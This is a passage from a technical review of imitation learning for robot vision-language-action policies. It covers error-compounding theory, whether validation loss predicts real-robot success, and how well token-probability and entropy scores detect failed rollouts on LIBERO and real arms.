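Ross and colleagues also cite a worst case that resembles teacher forcing. A model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item and is wrong 1% of the time. When it has to predict each item from its own previous output instead, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100.

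The bound overstates the effect of small errors because it counts any departure from the expert's action as a mistake. With OpenVLA, a wrist rotation that is one bin off would count. Ross and colleagues therefore introduce $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it visits has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $T$. If a wrong action can send the bowl off the table, $u$ is as large as the number of steps left in the task.

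To have a low error rate in the states it reaches, a policy needs training data from those states. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, an algorithm that runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data, and retrains the policy. Ordinary demonstrations lack these corrections unless the demonstrator happened to make the same mistakes.

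### When log loss avoids the quadratic cost

Autoregressive policies train on log loss, and here the theory is kinder. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a bound that need not grow with the length of the task. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. If the expert is deterministic and is one of those policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

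$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is now expected reward, so higher is better, and $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. For a task that ends in success or failure, $R$ is 1. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 400. (The candidates in a real network are far more numerous, so the figure only illustrates the formula.)

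The proof by Foster and colleagues bounds the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a whole demonstration. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and log loss summed over a demonstration keeps it small. The resulting bound doesn't grow with the number of steps as long as the policy uses the same parameters throughout. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which starts from the error per step.

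They checked the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the gap between the imitator and the expert did not grow with the number of steps. Both had the same network architecture, so the imitator could always represent the expert. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complex expert, and the gap grew.

A VLA meets the assumption that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, but the assumption of a deterministic expert fails because human demonstrators vary. With a random expert, the gap may shrink only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, in which case halving it would take four times as many demonstrations.

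The most doubtful assumption is that the learner can represent the expert. OpenVLA receives only the current image, whereas a person remembers having just missed a grasp. If the demonstrator's next movement depended on that memory, no setting of OpenVLA's weights could reproduce that movement. The length of the task can then affect the error again, depending on how one measures the mismatch between learner and expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyses such learners and finds that, at least in the worst case, efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better than an error amplification proportional to the length.

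### Why continuous movements can be worse

The earlier arguments fail for robots because a robot's actions are real numbers. A learner can come very close to the expert's action in every state without ever matching it exactly, in which case $\epsilon$ equals 1 and the quadratic bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the trouble isn't just in the way one counts mistakes. They construct a family of problems that look easy. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. Yet for any algorithm that learns a smooth policy from demonstrations alone, with at most some noise that doesn't depend on the state, one of these problems produces an expected error of at least

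$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon_n$ is the scale of error a good learner can reach on the expert's own states after training on $n$ demonstrations, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy's average action can vary. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. It applies until the error reaches the cap on the right.

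The proof uses two physical systems that can't be told apart from the demonstrations. Each system has an expert whose corrections stabilise it but would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore risks amplifying its errors in one of them.

This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid it. A policy can execute a chunk of several movements before taking its next observation, or use randomness that varies with the state, as diffusion policies do. Demonstrations that are spread widely enough over the possible states also help. In their simulations of the hard system, ordinary regression accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunking improved the diffusion policy further.

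Dividing movements into bins makes an exact match possible again, but it introduces a rounding error, which Simchowitz and colleagues warn can itself compound exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, work out conditions under which it doesn't. For log-loss training on discretised actions from a random expert, they obtain, up to constants,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2\epsilon_q$$

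where $\epsilon_q$ is the rounding error. More demonstrations shrink the first term only. The result requires a stable physical system and a smooth policy, one whose action probabilities are similar in similar states. Grasping often fails the first requirement, because a few millimetres can decide whether the fingers close around the rim of a bowl or beside it.

The theory thus allows anything from error that doesn't depend on episode length to error that grows exponentially with it, and it doesn't determine which applies to OpenVLA in a kitchen. I would be wary of any argument that uses the quadratic bound alone to attribute a VLA's failures to compounding error.

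### How a drifting policy can stay confident

These bounds apply to the number of wrong actions or the lost reward, not to the token probabilities. They assume that the policy fits the demonstrations in the states the demonstrators visited. Once the robot leaves those states, the loss does not determine the policy's token probabilities, so they depend on how the network extrapolates.

The smoothness condition gives one reason to expect confidence to last. Cao and Xie limit how much the distribution over actions can change between two states. If $x$ is a state on the demonstrated path and $x'$ is where the robot has drifted, the condition implies

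$$\left|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x')\right| \le \kappa\left(\lVert x - x' \rVert\right)$$

for every action $a$, where $\kappa$ grows with the distance. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.01 per millimetre and the policy gives a complete movement a probability of 0.90 on the path. After a drift of 5 millimetres, the same movement still has a probability of at least 0.85, although the offset may be enough to miss the rim. After 60 millimetres the guarantee has fallen to 0.30, and the true probability could be anywhere above that.

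Cao and Xie remark that a smooth policy that leaves the expert's path behaves as if it were still on it. In their proof, this limits the errors, because the robot keeps making sensible movements. But it also makes the drift harder for a monitor to detect, because the token probabilities barely change early on, when a correction would be easiest.

Drift should raise the policy's entropy when it leaves the robot partway between situations that call for different movements. Suppose demonstrators reach for either of two cups, and the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.97 near the left-hand approach and 0.03 near the right-hand one. If the probability changes continuously, it must pass through 0.5 somewhere between them. Entropy will be high if the hand drifts into the region around that point, but the region may be so narrow that the hand crosses it in one step.

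Entropy should also rise in states where the demonstrations show different ways of recovering, because a spread-out distribution gives a lower loss there.

### Early evidence that fit is a poor guide to success

The bounds relate fit to performance in theory. In practice, this relation matters when researchers choose a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The usual criterion in machine learning is validation loss, the loss on examples kept out of training.

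Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested choosing checkpoints by validation loss on simulated arms, with policies that output continuous movements. They ran every checkpoint in the simulator to find the best one. Compared with that checkpoint, the one with the lowest validation loss or the last one saved had a success rate 10% to 100% lower in relative terms, where 100% lower means the policy never succeeded.

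In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) ruled out most of the usual explanations for a mismatch between loss and reward. Their main task was a simulated walker with continuous actions. The imitator had 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, the expert was deterministic, and the imitator's network could represent the expert's policy. Validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward from full rollouts fluctuated widely, even between consecutive weight updates. Unlimited fresh data did not stop the fluctuations. Averaging the weights during training sharply reduced them, which suggests that the walker's dynamics amplified noise from the training process. Theorems about the policy that minimises the loss don't cover this problem, because training in practice ends at one of many nearby policies.

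### 930 rollouts on a real arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, made the most detailed comparison on a physical robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball placed near two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations: ACT, which predicts chunks of movement by regression; Diffusion Policy; and two flow-matching VLAs, SmolVLA and π0.5. None of them outputs action tokens when deployed.

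The study scored 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts from ten ball positions. Because the four training losses are on different scales, it mainly used action error, the average absolute difference between the policy's joint movements and the demonstrator's.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between action error and success. $\rho$ is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success, and +1 if lower error always goes with lower success. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on recordings without the idle period before the demonstrator's first movement.

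| Policy | $\rho$ across checkpoints | $\rho$ expected from the number of demonstrations alone | $\rho$ among checkpoints with the same demonstrations | Rollouts in which the arm never started |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle period removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
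| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

The correlations in the first column are less encouraging when compared with those in the second. More demonstrations lower the action error and raise the success rate, which alone would produce correlations about as large as those in the first column. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not reliably predict which would do better.

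Policies with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90 across five entries, so ranking them from lowest to highest error gave the reverse of their ranking by success, except for one swapped pair. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest held-out error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

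Part of the inversion comes from how Cowling measured error. Each policy's error covers the movements it executes before taking a new observation, which is 100 steps for ACT but only 24 for Diffusion Policy, and errors grow further into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both execute 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

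Nearly all of that difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%. For SmolVLA, action error hardly predicted whether the arm would move ($\rho = -0.18$), but it predicted success once the arm had moved ($\rho = -0.81$). The second correlation may largely reflect the benefit of more data, because action error followed the number of demonstrations almost exactly in every policy.

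Held-out demonstrations can't reveal a failure to start, because the demonstrator always moved. They can even reward it, since staying still is the correct answer during the idle period. When Cowling removed that period from the training data, success in matched Diffusion Policy runs rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while the validation scores got slightly worse. (The two validation sets contain different frames, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.)

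The same failure could occur in a policy with action tokens. Suppose each demonstration begins with one second of stillness, recorded at 30 frames per second. In 29 of those frames the next action is to stay still, and in the last it is to move. If the frames look alike, the loss is lowest when the policy gives "stay still" a probability of about 0.97. Under greedy decoding, the arm then never moves, and the policy assigns "stay still" that same probability at every step until time runs out. This hypothetical example requires no unusual assumption about the network.

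In the same study, four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations from different random seeds started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their action errors differed by about 1%. Fit to the training demonstrations was misleading for comparing models trained on different amounts of data. Models trained on 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but succeeded least, so for ACT, higher training loss went with more success (a correlation of +0.86).

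The choice of measure also mattered for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. Their held-out loss rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error of their actual movements stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Their loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted movement at every level of corruption, which can get worse while the final movement improves. An autoregressive policy's log loss has no corruption step, so this particular divergence doesn't apply to it.

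The study covers one task, one arm and one laboratory. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points on each success rate. The room was also dimmer during the rollouts than during the recordings. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings moved the arm in only 2 of 50 attempts in the dimmer room, but the same checkpoints moved it in 16 of 50 attempts in a brighter room. Changed conditions therefore caused some of the failures to start, and held-out recordings from the original conditions can't test for this effect.

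Cowling compared checkpoints by their fit on the demonstrators' states, whereas a run-time monitor compares rollouts of one policy, using probabilities from states the robot reached itself. The inverted ranking is good evidence that a checkpoint can imitate the demonstrators more closely and still succeed less often, but it doesn't show whether token probabilities would have separated successful rollouts from failed ones.

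### Weighting the steps that matter

Averaging the error over all steps gives a harmless deviation in mid-air the same weight as one during the grasp. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the squared error of movements only in the parts of a demonstration that are critical to the task. In simulation and on real robots, this measure correlated better with success than the error over all steps did.

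The improvement suggests that some of the weak correlation comes from averaging, and that fit at the decisive moments is more informative. But the measure still uses recorded states, so it can't capture how objects respond to the policy's movements, and it can penalise a policy that solves the task in a way the demonstrators never used. Huang and colleagues consider it less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory.

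### Evidence from models that emit tokens

The nearest equivalents for autoregressive models are much smaller than Cowling's study. *Where to Look* (2026) tested a vision-language model that moves a viewpoint towards a target, without a robot arm. Training rewarded the model for matching the expert's action one step at a time. It matched 72.1% of the expert's actions on recorded states, but completed only 9.4% of episodes of roughly 30 decisions each. The paper attributes the gap to compounding error and the lack of any training on recovery.

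Most mismatches did no lasting harm. If every action had to match and mistakes were independent, a 72.1% match rate would give a success rate of about 1 in 18,000 over 30 decisions. The actual rate was more than a thousand times higher, so the model must often have recovered or reached the target by another route.

*Beyond Reconstruction Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning chunks of movement into tokens. It trains the same four-billion-parameter autoregressive VLA with each and tests it on LIBERO's spatial suite. One method describes each joint or direction of movement by its low frequencies, as FAST does. The other, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the combinations of movements that vary most in the training data.

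The frequency method had a lower log loss than the other method (3.419 nats per token against 3.513) and a higher average success rate on the nine training tasks (86.2% against 83.2%). This is weak evidence that better fit goes with more success. The order of the success rates reversed in one of three training runs, and the loss was measured in only one run on one task, where the method with the higher loss succeeded in 48 of 50 rollouts and the frequency method in 45. The two methods also produce different tokens, so the lower loss partly reflects tokens that are easier to predict.

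The policy completed one task in 90% of rollouts with a loss of 3.419 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of only 0.033 for the demonstrator's token. With this tokenizer, a policy can succeed often while giving each exact token a low probability, presumably because many neighbouring tokens decode to nearly the same movement.

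## Recorded episodes: do token probabilities separate failure from success?

The most direct test is to log a policy's token probabilities during many rollouts, then check whether they show lower confidence in failed rollouts than in successful ones. For OpenVLA on the long tasks of LIBERO-10, the usual confidence scores hardly separate failures from successes. The separation is better on some other suites, and it depends heavily on how researchers reduce the values from hundreds of steps to one score.

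### Token scores against detectors that read internal features

*SAFE* makes the broadest comparison. Gu and colleagues ran OpenVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, where the policies succeeded in 53.7% and 60.2% of rollouts. They also collected 780 rollouts of π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. For each rollout, they computed the four token scores in the first rows of the table below, using either the highest value reached or the sum of the values over time, whichever worked better.

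They compared these scores with two small networks whose input is the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it scores the tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) rates each step separately and adds up the ratings, while an LSTM processes the steps in order. They trained both on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. Each cell below gives two AUROCs, the first for new rollouts of the training tasks and the second for three held-out tasks.

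| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest negative log-probability | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.49 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Largest entropy | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Average entropy | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.46 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.75 | not tested |
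| Feature detector (LSTM) | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| Feature detector (MLP) | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.64 |

OpenVLA's token scores separate failure from success about as well as guessing. π0-FAST's scores look better in simulation but are unstable. Its 0.63 for largest entropy is an average over three random choices of held-out tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

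Other laboratories have confirmed the OpenVLA result. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested the same four scores on its own LIBERO-10 rollouts. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't. The token scores got between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper's own feature detector got 0.83 to 0.85. Godwin's *CalVLA* also reports a below-chance baseline.

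The feature detectors have an advantage because they were trained on labelled failures, while the token scores involve almost no fitting. The spread of ten sampled actions is a fairer comparison because it needs no training either. For OpenVLA, the spread reached 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.45 and 0.50 for average entropy. Since the actions are sampled from the same token probabilities used to compute the entropy, the spread's higher scores show that the policy's action distribution contains a modest signal that average entropy misses.

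The likely reason is that spread depends on the distance between actions. It barely changes when probability is split between two neighbouring bins, but changes a lot when the split is between an open and a closed gripper. When Gu and colleagues measured the parts of the movement separately, the gripper alone gave 0.62 and 0.64, nearly as much as the full action. Position gave 0.55 and 0.59, and orientation 0.48 and 0.55.

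The two policies also fail differently on LIBERO-10. According to *SAFE*, π0-FAST mostly fails by producing unstable movements that carry the arm out of the camera's view, while OpenVLA usually freezes or shakes around one position. Unstable movements seem more likely than a frozen arm to come with spread-out token probabilities. That would explain the higher scores for π0-FAST, though nobody has tested this directly.

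### What a value near 0.5 can hide

A score with an AUROC near 0.5 may still work for some failures and mislead for others. Suppose failures come in several types. Type $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of all failures, and $A_j$ is the chance that a failure of this type gets a higher risk score than a random success. The overall AUROC is the weighted mean

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_j w_j A_j$$

If 30% of failures are hesitant grasps with an AUROC of 0.90 and 70% are confident stalls with an AUROC of 0.35, the overall AUROC is $0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.35 = 0.515$, which is close to chance. The score would still detect the hesitant grasps well, but it would tend to rate the confident stalls as safer than successful rollouts.

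A high AUROC can hide just as much variation among failures. An AUROC of 0.84 could mean that all failures are moderately easy to detect, or that three quarters of them have an AUROC of 0.95 and the rest can't be distinguished from successes at all.

Values slightly below 0.5 are also easy to overinterpret. Tang and colleagues got 0.468 for OpenVLA's mean entropy on LIBERO-10, so in 53% of pairs the failed rollout had lower entropy than the successful one. I think this is weak evidence that failures have lower entropy. They tested about 250 rollouts, so the standard error is roughly 0.04, and the half of the data they used for tuning gave 0.51.

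Researchers would have to label failures by type to calculate an AUROC for each type. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to watch each failed rollout, mark where the failure began and identify its type, such as a drop, a wrong object or a collision. But they used the annotations only to study timing, so we can't tell from the published AUROCs whether the confident failures were reaches for the wrong object, missed grasps or something else.

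### No trace, or a trace that averaging hides

Failures can look confident on average for two reasons. In some, the token probabilities never leave the range seen in successful rollouts, so no summary of them will reveal the failure. In others, the probabilities spread out for a while, which the average hides but a better summary could recover.

Take a successful rollout that lasts 250 steps with an entropy of 0.25 nats throughout, and compare it with two failures that run to a time limit of 500 steps:

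| | Entropy over time (nats) | Mean | Highest 70-step average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0.25 for 250 steps | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Failure with a diluted trace | 0.25 for 180 steps, 0.60 for 70, then 0.10 for 250 while the arm is frozen | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Failure with no trace | 0.25 for 250 steps, then 0.10 for 250 while the arm is frozen | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Both failures have a lower mean than the success, so mean entropy ranks them as safer. The highest 70-step average identifies the failure with the diluted trace and misses the other one. (A monitor could also raise an alarm when entropy is unusually low, but a policy may be just as certain while it carries a bowl smoothly to a plate.)

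Tang and colleagues tried this kind of summary on OpenVLA. They averaged the seven entropies at each step, averaged the results over a sliding window, and kept the highest window average in each rollout. They tuned the method on half of each suite's rollouts and tested it on the other half.

| Suite | Success rate | Mean entropy | Highest 70-step window | Tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
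| Spatial | 79.6% | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| Goal | 76.2% | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Object | 68.0% | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| LIBERO-10 | 54.2% | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 |

The window raises the AUROC on every suite, which suggests that many failures do leave a trace in the token probabilities. This trace seems to last longer than the brief spike Tang and colleagues describe. In their results, windows of 50 to 90 steps, which they convert to 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, worked best on LIBERO-10. Using the single highest step or averaging the highest 5% of steps did worse than the plain mean, because successful rollouts have short spikes too.

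The timing of failures is also evidence against simple dilution. In the GPT-5.2 annotations, OpenVLA's failures on LIBERO-10 began on average 40% of the way through the rollout. If entropy rose at that point and stayed high, the higher values would cover 60% of the steps and noticeably raise the mean. So entropy either fell again well before the rollout ended or never rose.

In addition to the window, the tuned version gives each of the seven action dimensions its own weight and changes the weight of entropy at steps where the movement reverses direction. Including the window's length, it has nine settings, which were chosen to separate successes from failures in the tuning half.

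On all four suites, the search gave the gripper the highest weight allowed, which fits the result for sampled actions in *SAFE*. The weight on reversals is less convincing. Tang and colleagues argue that entropy is more informative when the arm shakes, and the search did give reversals the highest weight allowed for Spatial and LIBERO-10. For Object and Goal, however, it gave them the lowest, so entropy at those steps hardly counted. This weight may not matter much, because the settings tuned on Spatial reached 0.780 on Object and 0.819 on Goal, about as good as the settings tuned on those suites.

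On LIBERO-10, the settings from Spatial reached only 0.715. A simpler version, which kept the window and the reversal weight but did not weight the dimensions separately, reached 0.738. The 0.838 therefore depends on labelled successes and failures from LIBERO-10 itself. Using those labels makes the method partly a trained detector, although its only inputs are token probabilities and the direction of movement.

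### Longer failures and the highest value

Episode length affects any score that takes a maximum over time. Failed LIBERO rollouts run to the time limit, so they are longer than successful ones and have more chances to produce a high value. *SAFE* points out that a detector that only counted elapsed steps would perfectly separate failures from successes.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose entropy behaves identically in successes and failures, and windows are independent of each other. If a failed rollout has $m$ windows and a successful one has $n$, the highest of all $m+n$ windows is equally likely to be any of them, so

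$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

A failure of 490 steps contains seven separate 70-step windows, and a success of 280 steps contains four. Even if entropy contained no information about failure, this difference in length alone would give an AUROC of 7/11, or 0.64. Tang and colleagues got 0.699 with the window on LIBERO-10, and they describe no correction for length.

Real windows from one rollout resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller. The result for the single highest step is also evidence against a purely mechanical explanation. The same formula applies to single steps, so length should have inflated that score too, yet it did worse than the mean. This evidence isn't decisive, because sharp spikes may occur mainly while the robot handles objects. A long stall at the end would then add no spikes, but it could still add windows of moderately high entropy.

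Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting every LIBERO rollout to the length of the shortest one for the same task. Their OpenVLA token scores of 0.44 to 0.54 come from these shortened rollouts. Cutting the rollouts removes the unfair advantage but can also discard some or all of a failure. If a failure begins at step 200 and runs to a 500-step limit, but the shortest success takes 220 steps, the comparison includes only 20 steps of the failure.

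The real-arm rollouts in the same study didn't need to be cut, because each task ran for a fixed time whatever the outcome. The token scores of π0-FAST on these rollouts were between 0.46 and 0.59, so the weak results aren't just a product of cutting rollouts short. However, a successful robot keeps running after it has finished, in situations the demonstrations may not cover, so its entropy might rise then and make successes look riskier.

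As another check, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports balanced accuracies, and those of the token scores were at chance. They were at chance even though an alarm at any step of a failed rollout counted as a detection, which gave longer failures more time to trigger one.

Nobody has published the windowed score on rollouts of equal length. Until someone does, I'd treat the rise from 0.468 to 0.699 on LIBERO-10 as an upper estimate of how much failure signal is lost by averaging.

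### Hard tasks and failed attempts

Differences in difficulty between tasks could account for much of these AUROCs. In the study by Tang and colleagues, OpenVLA's success rates on LIBERO-10 ranged from 22% for putting both moka pots on the stove to 80% for putting cream cheese and butter in the basket. Based on the published success rates, a score that ranked episodes only by their task's failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.72 on Spatial, 0.71 on Goal, 0.65 on Object and 0.69 on LIBERO-10.

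A score that reflects only which task is being attempted cannot do better than this, apart from sampling error. The windowed score on LIBERO-10, at 0.699, is therefore no better than knowing which tasks are hard. On Spatial, mean entropy reached 0.845, well above 0.72, so it must separate some failed attempts from successful attempts at the same task.

The same caution applies to the feature detectors. Their AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.73 for OpenVLA on familiar tasks are about what they could get by learning which tasks usually fail. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the MLP version predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when little could have gone wrong yet, so it may have recognised a difficult task or starting arrangement.

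The real-arm data are more informative because every task had equal numbers of successes and failures, so knowing the task did not help predict the outcome. The MLP detector still reached 0.87 on familiar tasks, so it must have picked up differences between attempts at the same task. The token scores for those tasks were between 0.51 and 0.59.

Pooling tasks can also hide a signal. Suppose that in one task every success has an entropy of 0.10 and every failure 0.15, while in another every success has 0.30 and every failure 0.35. Entropy separates failures from successes perfectly within each task, but if the low-entropy task fails in 40 of 50 rollouts and the high-entropy task in 10 of 50, the pooled AUROC is 0.36. Published token scores pool several tasks, so a pooled AUROC near 0.5 doesn't rule out useful separation within one of them. A monitor with a separate threshold for each task might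 do better than the pooled results.

This may partly explain why Spatial and LIBERO-10 differ so much. All ten Spatial tasks ask the robot to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place changes, so entropy values from different tasks should be comparable. LIBERO-10 tasks involve stoves, drawers, mugs, books and a microwave, and their normal levels of entropy probably differ. They also have several stages, so a rollout contains more routine movement to dilute any sign of failure and more points where a harmless choice raises entropy.

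But the Object suite doesn't fit this account. Its tasks are short and nearly identical (pick up one grocery item and place it in the basket), yet mean entropy reached only 0.542. Something about the failures themselves must matter too. The kinds of failure may also depend on the test set-up, since OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0% of Object rollouts in this study but in 88.0% of those run by Zollo and Zemel.

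### Confidence before the first movement

In their calibration study, Zollo and Zemel mostly measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the first action, before the robot had moved. Their main metric, expected calibration error, groups rollouts by similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate.

OpenVLA's error was 0.060 on Object, 0.088 on Spatial, 0.151 on Goal and 0.381 on LIBERO-10. The policy succeeded in 53.2% of LIBERO-10 rollouts, so if its confidence was too high throughout, an error of 0.381 means its confidence averaged about 0.91.

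The low error on Spatial could mean that the first action's probabilities predict success there, or only that their average happens to be close to the success rate of 82.8%. The Brier score, where lower is better, helps to distinguish these explanations. Always predicting the success rate $r$ would give a score of $r(1-r)$.

| Suite | Brier score of first-step confidence | Brier score of always predicting the success rate |
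| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Spatial | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| Goal | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

On every suite, a constant forecast equal to the success rate would have been better, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot, though it has the benefit of hindsight because that rate comes from the same rollouts. Zollo and Zemel ran a related check by replacing each rollout's confidence with the average for its suite. Brier scores generally changed little, so the variation in confidence between rollouts added little to the forecast.

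One of the seven tokens seems to be almost certain in nearly every first action. When Zollo and Zemel used the highest of the seven token probabilities as the confidence, the average calibration error over the four suites was 0.251. That equals the average failure rate, which is the error you'd get by predicting certain success every time. The token is probably the gripper's, since the gripper nearly always starts open.

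Most failures haven't begun before the robot moves, so it isn't surprising that the probabilities at that point reveal little. Zollo and Zemel therefore also tracked confidence during the rollouts on Spatial, Object and Goal. The gap in average confidence between successes and failures tended to be widest about halfway through and to close near the end. You'd expect the gap to close if a policy that can no longer succeed still makes familiar movements.

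The halfway point comes later in a longer episode, though. It is step 50 in a success that takes 100 steps and step 110 in a failure that runs for 220. Part of the gap may come from comparing an early stage of a successful attempt with a late stage of a failed one.

On these three suites, averaging all the confidence values so far improved the Brier score throughout the rollout. Averaging removes noise from single steps, so it helps when a failing policy is slightly less confident for a long time, but it hurts when the policy is much less confident for only a few seconds.

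A drop in confidence can precede a failure, but it can also occur in an episode that succeeds. In one rollout of "put the wine bottle on the rack", OpenVLA's confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through and stayed low, and the robot knocked the bottle down. An alarm triggered when confidence fell into the lowest 10% of values for that stage could have stopped the arm before it touched the bottle. In another rollout, confidence fell below the same limit during the grasp, but the robot still succeeded.

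Even in the first case, the log doesn't show why confidence fell. The policy may have given similar probabilities to two ways of gripping the bottle and chosen the worse one. Or an unusual starting position may have spread out the probabilities and separately made the grasp harder. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which they can't do with recordings of ordinary rollouts.

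### Learning when to ask for help

A small network could use the full token statistics if a single number loses too much information. *INSIGHT* tries this with π0-FAST on a real arm in a toy kitchen, on tasks such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot. For each token in a chunk of movement, the method records the entropy, the negative log-probability and two measures computed from the raw scores before softmax. A transformer with about 300,000 parameters takes this sequence as input and predicts whether the robot needs help at that step. It does not receive the images or the policy's internal features.

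An annotator labelled each step as needing help if the proposed movement didn't contribute to the task. The comparison method raised an alarm when entropy alone exceeded a threshold, set so that it should miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. On 160 rollouts in familiar arrangements, the results were as follows (the false-alarm rates follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall, so they are approximate):

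| | Entropy threshold | Transformer on token statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps needing help that raised an alarm | 82% | 78% |
| Other steps that raised an alarm | 64% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 48% | 89% |

The threshold is barely useful because it goes off most of the time, whether the policy fails or succeeds. The transformer does far better with information from the same output distributions. This is the best evidence that an autoregressive policy's token statistics can contain a strong failure signal even when a simple summary of them predicts failure at close to chance.

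It isn't clear what the transformer learned. π0-FAST's tokenizer uses fewer tokens for chunks with simple movements, so the transformer might detect a stalled arm from the sequence length alone. The familiar rollouts also came from only four starting arrangements per task, so the test steps were probably very similar to the training steps. On 469 rollouts with new positions and unfamiliar objects, accuracy fell to 69%, and the transformer detected only 43% of the steps that needed help.

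*INSIGHT* also measured the share of steps at which each method raised an alarm. Unlike an episode's maximum, this share doesn't rise just because a failed episode runs longer. With a stricter threshold, calibrated on the outcomes of whole episodes, entropy raised an alarm at 11.8% of steps in failed episodes and 3.1% in successful ones. For the transformer trained on step labels, the rates were 47.2% and 4.7%. Even plain entropy was therefore high more often in π0-FAST's failed episodes, although it stayed below the threshold at most of their steps.

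The classifier transferred reasonably well to another version of the policy. After training on all the real-arm rollouts, it predicted with 82% accuracy whether a separately fine-tuned π0-FAST succeeded or failed in LIBERO-10 episodes. Episode length may have helped, because failed episodes run longer and give the classifier more steps at which to raise an alarm.

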